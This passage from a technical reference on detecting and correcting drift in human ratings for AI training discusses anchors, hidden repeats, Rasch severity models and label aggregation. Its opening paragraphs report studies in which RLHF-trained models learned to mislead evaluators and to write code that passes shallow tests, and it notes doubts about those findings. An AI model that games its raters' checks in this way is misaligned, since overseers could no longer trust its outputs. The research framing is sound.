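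The time limits applied to these evaluators, not to the people whose labels trained the models. In the first row of the table, those people had no time limit. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether hurried labels teach a model to mislead. It also had no group of evaluators with more time, so it can't show how much the limits contributed to the errors. The limits were tight for the reading task, since the average passage of about 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes to read.

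The programming task comes closer to testing the effect of hurried labels. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers designed the reward to imitate this shortcut, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong. The labels came from a rule, not from people, but the result illustrates how a model could learn to exploit a check that most raters perform in the same limited way.

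The findings are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected these in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not repeat the other experiments, so those results are unconfirmed rather than refuted. The experiments also used small models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages would not carry over to current systems even if the experiments were sound.

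*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with different measures. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also made misleading language more common, including vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. This supports the concern that training for approval can reward misleading answers, but it doesn't show whether time pressure makes this worse.

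### From a working condition to a trained model

To show that a working condition changes a model's behaviour, researchers would have to vary the condition, train models on the resulting labels and compare what the models do. Each of the studies above covers only part of this sequence. Singhal and colleagues started from existing labels, and Shapira and colleagues from existing reward models. Kern and colleagues varied the labelling screen and trained a model on each set of labels, but those models classified tweets, and nobody optimised another model against them.

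*RLHS* (2025) comes closest to testing how rating conditions affect a trained model, though the condition it varied was the timing of the rating. It trained two versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as shopping assistants. One learned from satisfaction ratings given immediately after the advice, and the other from ratings that took some of the later consequences into account. The version trained with hindsight did better on every measure in tests outside their training setting. This is evidence that the timing of ratings can affect a trained model. But the hindsight was simulated, and a later rating changes what the rater knows, whereas hurry or low pay would have to act through the rater's attention or judgment.

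Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also label the responses, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. A developer could test this by having prompt writers label the responses to half of their own prompts and other people label the rest.

Researchers could also extend the experiment on time limits from the previous section by training a separate reward model on each group's labels. They would optimise the same starting model against each reward model, then compare the length and accuracy of the resulting models' answers. They would need to repeat the training several times per group, as Wu did, because two training runs can differ by chance. People with plenty of time would have to judge the final answers, since hurried evaluators might favour the same long answers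 that the hurried raters did.

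## How can drift be detected?

The average score of a model's outputs can change because the outputs have changed or because the raters have. Whether a developer can tell these apart depends mostly on how they set up the rating work, since some kinds of drift cannot be detected in ordinary data.

### What to record

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Telling a change in people's judgment from a change in who is working |
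| The time of every label | Finding out whether a shift began on a certain date or builds up during a session |
| The condition: screen, guidelines, pay, time limit, contractor | Linking a shift to a possible cause |
| A separate random item order for each rater | Telling the effect of a late position from the effect of a difficult item |
| Items that several raters share within a period | Comparing raters with one another |
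| Items that appear in more than one period | Comparing the whole group with its own past |

Developers should also keep the labels they don't use. NVIDIA's researchers kept only the three closest labels for each pair, which makes sense for training data. But if some raters had started to judge differently from the rest, this rule would have removed much of the evidence.

### When no item appears in both periods

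Suppose a group of raters scores 500 outputs in week 1 and 500 different outputs in week 4, and the average falls from 3.8 to 3.4. If the two sets are equally difficult to judge, the measurement model from the first section gives

$$\bar{Y}_4 - \bar{Y}_1 \approx (\bar{\mu}_4 - \bar{\mu}_1) + (\gamma_4 - \gamma_1)$$

The first bracket is the change in the quality of the outputs, and the second is the shift that all the raters share. We know only that they add up to −0.4. The outputs may be 0.4 points worse. They may be just as good as before, with all the raters scoring 0.4 points lower. Or they may be 0.3 points better, with all the raters scoring 0.7 points lower.

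More data of the same kind can't separate drift from a change in output quality. If we add any number to $\gamma_4$ and subtract it from the quality of every week-4 output, the model predicts exactly the same labels for every rater and every output, so the two quantities are not identifiable. Having several raters score each output within a week doesn't help, because it only shows how they differ from one another. Employing the same people in both weeks rules out a change in the workforce, but they could still all change their idea of what a 4 means.

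Detecting drift between two weeks requires a common basis for comparing the scores. Raters can score the same outputs in both weeks, or the developer can compare their scores with correct answers fixed in advance. A third option is to assign outputs to weeks at random. If a developer collects 1,000 outputs before the work starts and randomly assigns half to week 1 and half to week 4, the two halves should be about equally good, so a clear difference in average scores probably comes from the raters.

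### Gold items

A gold item has a known correct label, so it can reveal a shift even if every rater makes the same mistake. Most projects use gold items to find careless raters and count only how many each rater gets wrong, which can miss the direction of a shift.

Suppose a developer mixes 40 gold pairs into the comparisons each month. The longer response is correct in 20 pairs and the shorter one in the other 20. Raters make two mistakes in each group in the first month, and ten mistakes in total in the second. Five mistakes in each group would suggest that the raters had become careless. If they instead made two mistakes where the longer response is correct and eight where the shorter one is, that would suggest they had started to favour length.

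Gold items work less well when the correct answer is obvious, because a rater can become much stricter about borderline answers and still reject every absurd one. In the CIFAR-10H data, some people passed most of their attention checks while their accuracy on other items fell sharply. But with harder gold items, the correct label may only be the opinion of whoever wrote it, and for a letter of condolence there may be no correct label at all.

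Raters may also recognise gold items and take more care over them. If 5% of a rater's work comes from a set of 50 gold items, the rater will have seen 50 gold items after 1,000 items, as many as the set contains. Raters who talk on forums can warn each other about gold items sooner. The gold items would then show how people work when they know they are being checked. A developer can look for this effect by adding new gold items regularly and comparing error rates on the new and old ones.

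### Anchor items

Having raters score the same outputs again at intervals can reveal drift. Because these outputs, called anchor items, haven't changed, any consistent change in their scores must come from the rating process, so they don't need a correct label.

Suppose a panel scores 20 responses in week 1, and scores them again in week 4 among its ordinary work. The average falls from 3.8 to 3.4. For each response, we subtract the later score from the earlier one, and the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is

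$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.18$$

With 20 differences, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.09 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the estimated shift is 0.4 ± 0.37 points. The panel has probably become stricter, but the data are consistent with anything from a trivial change of 0.03 points to a large one of 0.77.

Twenty items are also too few for a negative result to be reliable. If the true shift were 0.4 points, this test would miss it about 44% of the time. Detecting that shift 80% of the time would take about 34 items, and detecting a 0.2-point shift at the same rate would take about 128. Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor used the same kind of test, but on AI raters.

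The interval accounts for chance in which responses the developer picked as anchors, but not in which people were on the panel. If five people score every response, a fall of 0.4 points in the average could mean that all five became slightly stricter, or that one person's scores dropped by two points. Only the first is a shared bias, so the developer should also calculate the shift for each rater.

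Comparisons need many more anchors because each label carries less information. Suppose raters judge 200 anchor pairs twice, and the second time they switch to the longer response on 30 pairs and away from it on 15. The share of pairs on which they prefer the longer response has risen by 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

The choice of anchors can create a false shift. If a developer picks the responses with the highest scores in week 1, some of them will have scored well by luck, and their average will probably fall in week 4 even if raters' standards haven't changed. Choosing the anchors at random before anyone scores them avoids this. The developer should also replace some anchors over time, because a response from an old model may look worse beside newer ones, and its score could fall even though raters judge the newer responses as they always did.

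Memory is harder to deal with. If raters remember half of the anchors and repeat their earlier scores, a true shift of 0.4 points will look like 0.2. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting a pool of responses and holding back half until week 4, so that nobody scores the same response twice. This requires more responses, because the two halves will differ somewhat in quality by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, each week needs about 63 responses to match the precision of the 20 repeated anchors.

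### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that a rater has already labelled and is given again without being told. Each rater's new label is compared with their own earlier label, so differences can't be due to people joining or leaving the project.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each rater's work should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five people each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify most people who answer at random but not to measure consistency precisely. Someone who gives the same label 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 60% and 95% on 20 repeats.

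To detect drift, we have to compare the number of ratings that changed from "good" to "bad" with the number that changed from "bad" to "good". A consistency rate doesn't measure drift because it counts both kinds of change the same way.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats to check their own judgment. They were studying why the phrase "rather than" has become so common in research papers on natural language processing (NLP). Two of the researchers each read 1,000 passages containing the phrase, in two batches of 500 on different days, and marked it as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They didn't know whether a passage came from 2019 or 2026, and each saw the passages in a different random order. In each batch, 40 passages from early on appeared again later under new identifiers.

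A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and A2 to 67 (84%). A1 switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so those changes show no clear direction. A2 switched to "annoying" twice and never away from it, but two changes will go in the same direction half the time by chance, so that isn't evidence of drift either.

But A2 marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. Each hidden repeat was in the same batch as the original, and no passage appeared in both batches, so the repeats could reveal a change in A2's standard during a day's work but not between days.

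The 80 repeats were also too few to detect a rise of 4.4 percentage points, which would add only three or four "annoying" labels. The test that Zamaraeva and colleagues used needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, for significance at the usual 5% level.

Random sampling gives better evidence here than the repeats do. The 2026 passages in both batches came from the same kinds of sample in nearly the same proportions, so only chance should have made the second batch more annoying. A simple comparison of the two rates suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The true probability is probably higher, because A2's annoying passages tended to come from the same papers and so were not independent.

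In a later session, both raters labelled another set that mixed real papers with papers written by AI models. A1's rate for 2026 passages, which had been about 11.5% in both earlier batches, rose to 17.9%, while A2's fell to 5.0%. The average of the two hardly changed, from 10.8% in the second batch to 11.5%, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed both changes.

A1 reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase with practice, which fits the rise but not A2's fall. The mix of material could also have mattered. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier research in which people applied a category more or less readily depending on how common it was in the sample. If the same happens with AI outputs, raters may start to object to smaller faults as models improve and serious faults become rare.

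The random order protected the study's main comparison by mixing passages from 2019 and 2026 throughout each batch. If A2 became easier to annoy, this would have affected both groups. Zamaraeva and colleagues had studied the first batch before labelling the second, so they could have been looking for patterns they had already found. To address this, they also repeated their analyses within each batch. One pattern, A1's greater annoyance at sentences with "we" as the subject, appeared only in the second batch.

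The study shows how easily a reasonable number of repeat ratings can miss a change. This matters for preferences between AI outputs because, like judgments of annoyance, they have no right answer. The study can't be used to estimate how much paid raters drift, since its raters were two researchers judging sentences from papers.

### Random assignment and paradata

Anchors and repeats can show that labels have shifted, but not why. If a contractor introduces a shorter time limit in week 3 and the anchor scores fall, the cause may be the time limit, new guidelines or a change in the news.

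A developer can separate these causes by introducing the change for a random half of the raters first. Suppose both halves average 3.8 before the change and draw their outputs from the same pool. In week 3, the half with the new time limit averages 3.5 and the other half 3.7. We can attribute the 0.2-point difference to the limit without using anchors, because both halves judge outputs of the same average quality in the same week. But the comparison doesn't show why the other half's average fell by 0.1 points. The outputs may have got worse, or a drift may be affecting all raters.

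Collecting paradata, such as timestamps and revisions, takes little extra work because the labelling software already records them. They can suggest where to look for the cause of drift. For example, if anchor scores fall only among people who have worked for more than three hours, fatigue becomes a more likely explanation. But paradata describe how people work rather than what they decide, so they can miss raters who change their standard without changing their speed. They can also be ambiguous, since a long time on one item may mean careful reading or a phone call.

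Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a developer tests 20 raters every week for 12 weeks at the 5% level, about 12 of the 240 tests will signal drift even if no rater has drifted. A warning about one rater in one week is therefore a reason to collect more data before acting.

### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

On most projects each rater sees different outputs, so a low average may mean a strict rater or an unlucky share of the work. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates quality and severity together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

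$$\log \frac{P_{c+1}}{P_c} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $P_c$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives output $i$ a score of $c$ on criterion $d$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the next higher score, for example a 4 instead of a 3. These odds rise with the output's quality, $\theta_i$, and fall with the rater's severity, $\rho_r$, the difficulty of getting high scores on the criterion, $\delta_d$, and the threshold $\tau_c$, which is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. In this model a positive $\rho$ means a strict rater, whereas in the measurement model it raised the score.

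Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, the rater a severity of 0.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.2 and the step from 3 to 4 a threshold of 0.3. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are then 0.5, so a rater who gives one of those two scores will give the 4 about 62% of the time. If severity rises to 1.0, the log-odds fall to zero and the two scores become equally likely.

The model also accounts for severity having less effect on scores near the ends of the scale. With thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an increase in severity of 0.5 lowers the expected score of a middling output from 3.0 to 2.5, but that of an excellent one only from 4.8 to 4.7. Anchors near the top of the scale are therefore of little use for measuring severity. As a developer's models improve, the same increase in severity will also have a smaller effect on average scores.

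Cong and colleagues applied the model to ratings of AI outputs. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open AI models score the same summaries, then fitted one Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the AI models' scores.

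The quality estimates from people and AI models had a correlation of only 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven largest AI models. They also examined the residuals, the part of each score that quality, severity, criterion and thresholds don't explain. People and AI models had large residuals on different combinations of summary and criterion, with a correlation of just 0.09 across the 6,400 combinations. The AI models had unusually large residuals on consistency, and people had them on coherence.

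Residuals could also help detect drift. If a rater's residuals for accuracy became mostly negative in one month while those for tone became mostly positive, the rater's priorities would have changed even though their overall severity had not. Cong and colleagues did not look for such changes, and their model gives each rater one severity for the whole project.

To let severity vary with time, we can replace $\rho_r$ with

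$$\rho_{rt} = \rho_r + \omega_t + \eta_{rt}$$

The term $\omega_t$ is the change in severity that all raters share in period $t$, and $\eta_{rt}$ is how far rater $r$ departs from that shared change. Both are zero in the first period, and in later periods the $\eta$ terms average zero across raters. This form was added for this reference, but the study of the Golden State Examination described earlier also estimated a severity for each rater in each of five periods. Estimating a separate value for each period requires many labels per rater. Fitting a straight line through time requires fewer, but it would blur a sudden change, such as one caused by new guidelines.

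The extended model still needs anchors. Scores depend only on the difference between quality and severity, so adding 0.5 to every rater's severity in week 4 and 0.5 to the quality of every week-4 output leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Unless week 4 has outputs in common with another week, $\omega_4$ can take any value. Software can still produce an estimate by setting the average severity to zero in each week, but that assumes there is no shared drift. Fitting a separate model every week has the same problem. The estimates will show which raters are strict compared with their colleagues, but a shift that affects everyone will look like a change in quality.

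For comparisons of two responses, where severity mostly cancels out, the developer can estimate the length weight $c$ in the previous section's reward formula separately for each week. A rising $c$ would mean that longer responses win more often than before. That could be drift, or the newest model's long responses could be better than the old model's. The developer can distinguish between these using anchor pairs, because their responses stay the same.

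### Inconsistency is not yet a condition effect

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets that were not designed for this purpose. People scored AI responses from 1 to 100 in PRISM, and the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms. The researchers used software to find very similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

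In PRISM, 136 of the similar pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent, and 27% of raters had at least one inconsistent pair. Only 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by hand and judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, had misunderstood the task or not read the response in four, and had a real but unsettled view in one. The researchers acknowledge that these are interpretations. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could have a stable preference about such an exchange, which helps explain why they put every greeting in the first group. A reply can also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

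For PluriHarms, the researchers picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
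| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Raters were about equally inconsistent on the last two requests, but the average rating shifted clearly on only one. On the app request, large differences in both directions nearly cancelled out, and the average moved by about one point. On the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points, so many raters must have moved in the same direction. Reporting only the share of inconsistent raters would make the two cases look alike.

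Even the 15-point difference isn't evidence of a condition effect, because the prompts were worded differently. A reader could reasonably think that a request to ignore alarms is more dangerous than one to suppress an automatic shutdown. To find a condition effect, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same and change the conditions under which people rate it.

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that inconsistency biases the overall verdict. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure is hard to confirm. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the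 less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, which would be 28 out of about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

The simulation also does not include a comparison with a random half of the raters. Some prompts have average scores close to 50, and almost any change in the panel could move those averages to the other side of 50.

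The measure of inconsistency has a larger problem because it doesn't use repeat ratings. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in that person's scores across random groups of prompts. A low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 20 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 90 to a request for methods may be reading carefully, while someone who gives both 85 may be reacting to the topic. The second person would be rated as more consistent.

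This could also explain the first section's finding that less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. People who judge each prompt on its details may find more prompts harmless. If so, removing the less consistent raters would make the panel stricter but its labels no more accurate.

Hidden repeats could provide stronger evidence if researchers combined them with random assignment. Suppose raters judge 200 pairs of AI responses with a five-minute limit and see all of them again a month later. This time, a random half of the raters, who account for 100 of the repeats, have two minutes, while the rest still have five.

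| Second time limit | Repeats | Same choice | Switched to the longer response | Switched to the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 100 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Two minutes | 100 | 70 | 24 | 6 |

Both groups repeat 70% of their choices, so a consistency test would show no difference between them. But the longer response gains 18 percentage points under the shorter limit and nothing under the original one.

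## How can drift be prevented or corrected?

Preventing drift is safer than correcting it, because correction requires estimating how far the labels have shifted, and that estimate is often imprecise. Most of the evidence for simple preventive measures comes from tasks other than rating AI outputs.

| Measure | Why it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pay scheme the same | A change affects everyone at once | Workers marked 41% more dips in graphs of starlight when Mao and colleagues paid them per mark instead of per minute |
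| Keep time allowances the same, and long enough | Hurried raters may all miss the same errors | Mostly raters' own reports that their allowances are too short |
| Write clear rules | Raters have less room to develop a new standard | Laux and colleagues found higher accuracy with clear rules, on photographs of entrances |
| Schedule breaks | Fatigue should fade with rest | Trainee radiologists' reports improved around lunchtime, but nobody assigned the breaks at random |
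| Hold recalibration sessions | Raters return to a fixed standard | Essay raters converged while team leaders passed on information about drift, but there was no comparison group |

Stable conditions protect comparisons within a project, but if every rater has only two minutes per comparison throughout, all the labels will be hurried.

Recalibration sessions can also cause drift. If raters discuss recent outputs until they agree, they may settle on a new standard, and agreement will rise even as the labels shift. Using the same examples in every session, with scores fixed in advance, makes this less likely.

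### Spreading outputs over raters and weeks

A developer who compares several models can give each rater outputs from all of them. A lenient rater then raises every model's average score instead of only one model's.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much this helps. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Three people rated every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and counted how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study were in the same direction in another.

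For English to German, rankings were about twice as repeatable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without this rule. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less. A rater who is strict about one subject can still disadvantage a system if they happen to receive its translations on that subject. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) likewise found that comparisons of two translation systems were more accurate when people rated the same passages for both.

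Giving raters equal workloads made rankings more repeatable for English-to-German translation, but English-to-Chinese rankings were more repeatable when a few people did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training to reduce differences between raters. Repeatable rankings can still be wrong. If one person rated everything, the ranking might hardly change from one study to the next, but it would reflect that person's preferences.

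The same reasoning applies to changes over time, though Riley and colleagues did not study them. Suppose model A deserves 3.8 and model B deserves 4.0 by the standard of week 1, and raters score everything 0.4 points lower in week 4. If raters score half of each model's outputs in each week, A averages 3.6 and B averages 3.8. Both averages are too low, but the difference between them is correct. If B doesn't exist until week 4, the developer can mix some of A's outputs into that week's work.

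This works only if the drift affects both models equally. If raters come to favour long answers and B's answers are longer, B gains an advantage even when the outputs are perfectly mixed.

### Subtracting an offset

If the developer didn't mix the outputs, anchor items can help to correct the scores afterwards. Suppose model A scored 3.8 in week 1 and model B scored 3.6 in week 4, so A appears to lead by 0.2. The 20 anchor items from the previous section fell by 0.4 points over the same period, with a margin of 0.37. Adding 0.4 to B's score gives

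$$3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0, \qquad 4.0 - 3.8 = 0.2$$

B now leads by 0.2 points, but the margin of error is too wide to rank the models. Given the uncertainty in the anchors alone, B could be anywhere from 0.17 points worse than A to 0.57 points better. The two averages are also uncertain, and if each comes from 500 outputs whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the combined margin of error is about 0.39 points. To rule out a tie with an estimated lead of 0.2 points, the developer would have needed about 100 anchors.

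The correction assumes that raters' strictness increased as much for B's outputs as for the anchors. If it increased mainly for long answers, and the anchors are short answers from an older model, then 0.4 is too small a correction for a model that writes long answers.

Anchors can measure a shift that all raters share, which most other corrections can't. But subtracting that shift doesn't remove effects that were already present in week 1.

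### Adjusting for severity

A simple way to adjust for severity is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. This assumes that all raters saw outputs of similar quality. Otherwise, someone who happened to get the worst outputs will look strict, and the adjustment will make those outputs look better than they are.

In Riley and colleagues' simulations, the adjustment made rankings only a little more repeatable when one rater judged all the systems on each document and workloads were equal. It helped much more when the work was unevenly distributed, so it can partly make up for a poor design.

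The adjustment can also remove real differences between models. If the developer applies it separately to each week, every rater's average becomes zero every week. If raters scored model A in week 1 and model B in week 4, both models then average zero, whichever is better.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) instead estimated severity with a Rasch model. They used ratings of AI outputs, released by OpenAI, in which fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles. The raters scored coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 17 model configurations and two baselines (human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article).

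Many of the summaries had only one rater. For the 371 with at least two, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to the large number of ratings of 7.

Their model allows both severity and the thresholds between scores to vary by rater, so it can distinguish a strict rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. Most raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

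Before the correction, T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. After the correction, this RLHF model and a smaller one with 1.3 billion parameters ranked above all the other models and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the average scores had misrepresented the models, partly because severe raters had scored the larger RLHF model.

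One reason to doubt the new ranking is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater should therefore have lowered every model's average by a similar amount, and correcting for ordinary severity should have changed the ranking very little.

But the researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries, so a rater could count as severe toward one source and lenient toward another. A rater who disliked one source's summaries would look severe toward that source, and the correction could remove a genuine preference. The separate fits also produce separate scales, and the paper describes no step that links them, so a zero for one source may not mean the same quality as a zero for another. The researchers tried to fit a single Rasch model that included the source but could not estimate it.

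The study had no independent measure of quality either, so it shows that a correction can change which model appears best, but not that the corrected ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call it a proof of concept. The study also didn't examine drift, and because the method measures each rater's severity relative to the others, it would miss a shift that all 15 shared.

Estimating each rater's severity requires raters to score some of the same outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, and warn against having a group of raters who score only outputs that nobody outside the group scores. But Riley and colleagues found that with a fixed budget, it was better to rate many documents once than half as many twice. A developer can compromise by having several raters score a small shared set of outputs and one rater score each of the others.

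Developers who want to test whether two models differ may need far more ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics.

### Estimating each rater's errors

For categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", many researchers use a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos with labels for emotions such as boredom and confusion, used the method in four steps:

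1. Estimate the correct label for each item from the raters' labels.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these estimates to calculate their error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

The formula for the third step is

$$\Pr(\text{true label is } k \mid \text{all labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{i} \Pr(\text{rater } i\text{'s label} \mid \text{true label is } k)$$

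where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$. Suppose half of all responses are harmful. Two lenient raters each flag 50% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones, and a third rater flags 90% and 5%. If only the third rater flags a response, a majority vote accepts it. But these labels have a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ if the response is harmful, and $0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.048$ if it is harmless. The method therefore gives it an 82% chance of being harmful.

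According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method does better than a majority vote when raters make different kinds of error, as they do here. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) mentions an extension for scores, which can correct for a rater who always scores too high.

We can multiply the probabilities only if raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. A shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose 100 of 200 responses are harmful, but in 30 of them the harm is in the last paragraph, and four hurried raters all miss it. The method will estimate that only 70 responses are harmful and that the four raters made no mistakes. If a fifth rater reads to the end and flags all 100, the method will count 30 of those flags as false alarms and estimate that this rater wrongly flags 23% of harmless responses.

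Gold items can help prevent or correct drift. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values when it combined the labels of two AI classifiers. Later rounds can move away from these values, so they don't guarantee a correct result. Keeping the gold labels fixed throughout is safer because an error on a gold item then always counts as an error.

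### Accuracy that changes over time

The original method assigns each rater a single set of error rates for the whole project. That may be reasonable for simple tasks, since Hata and colleagues found that accuracy changed little over months of work on photographs.

*A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) presents a model that allows each rater's accuracy to change over time. The model estimates the correct label for one item, updates its estimate of each rater's accuracy, and moves on to the next item. If a rater starts to disagree with the others halfway through, that rater's later labels count for less. The model treats an item's position in the dataset as time, which matches real time only if the items are in the order in which people labelled them.

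This approach also can't detect a shift that all raters share, because their labels still match and their estimated accuracy stays high. The model describes each rater by a single number, the chance that a label is right, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from one who has become strict.

Mou and colleagues designed a system that adjusts to changes in a person's accuracy by using their recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to give them the next case or leave it to a classifier. It performed better than systems that didn't account for time, though the tests used simulated experts. The system also needs feedback on whether the person's earlier decisions were right, which doesn't exist for a preference between two poems.

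### Reward models that include the rater or the condition

A reward model usually treats all raters as interchangeable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, added a correction for each rater, using scores from the PRISM dataset. If the reward model gives response $j$ a reward $r_j$, the predicted score from rater $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = a_i r_j + b_i$$

The offset $b_i$ is higher for lenient raters, and the slope $a_i$ is larger for those who use more of the scale. Because many people gave only a few scores, Raj moves each person's estimates toward the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

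$$w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much raters really differ and $V_i$ is the uncertainty in the estimate for rater $i$. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 15 points and single scores vary by 24 points. A rater whose six scores average 20 points below what we would expect gets an offset of −14. With 60 scores, the offset would be −19.

The correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points for 1,394 raters. Much of the gain came from learning which raters tend to give high or low scores, since part of it remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so they had no connection with the responses. The correction was less reliable with other underlying models. When Raj trained three Llama-type models to predict coherence scores, the correction made predictions worse for two of them.

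It also doesn't change which of two responses the reward model scores higher. Adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. If hurried labels have trained the model to score long answers higher, it will still do so.

Correcting each rater's scores toward the group's average doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. If everyone became stricter, the average would shift too. The method also assumes that each rater's offset and slope stay the same, so correcting for drift would require separate values for each period.

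To remove the effect of a condition, the developer can include the condition in the reward model. In the earlier example, hurried raters gave extra credit for length. If $h$ is 1 for labels from hurried raters and 0 for the others,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (q_A - q_B) + c\,h\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Suppose the developer gives a random half of the raters more time. These raters prefer the longer answer 43% of the time, while the hurried raters prefer it 55% of the time. The difference can be attributed to hurry, so the model can learn a value for $c$ from it. The developer then sets $h$ to 0 when using the reward model, which will favour the shorter answer.

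If every rater was hurried, $h$ is always 1 and developers can't tell from the labels whether raters wanted long answers or lacked time to read them. The same problem arises if hurried and unhurried raters saw different kinds of output. Developers also need records of the raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets available for analysis often have timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task.

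### Weighting and relabelling

Developers can also give suspicious labels less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) scores how far a cognitive bias might explain each choice, and comparisons with higher scores have less influence on the reward model. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct labels and labels that simulated biased raters.

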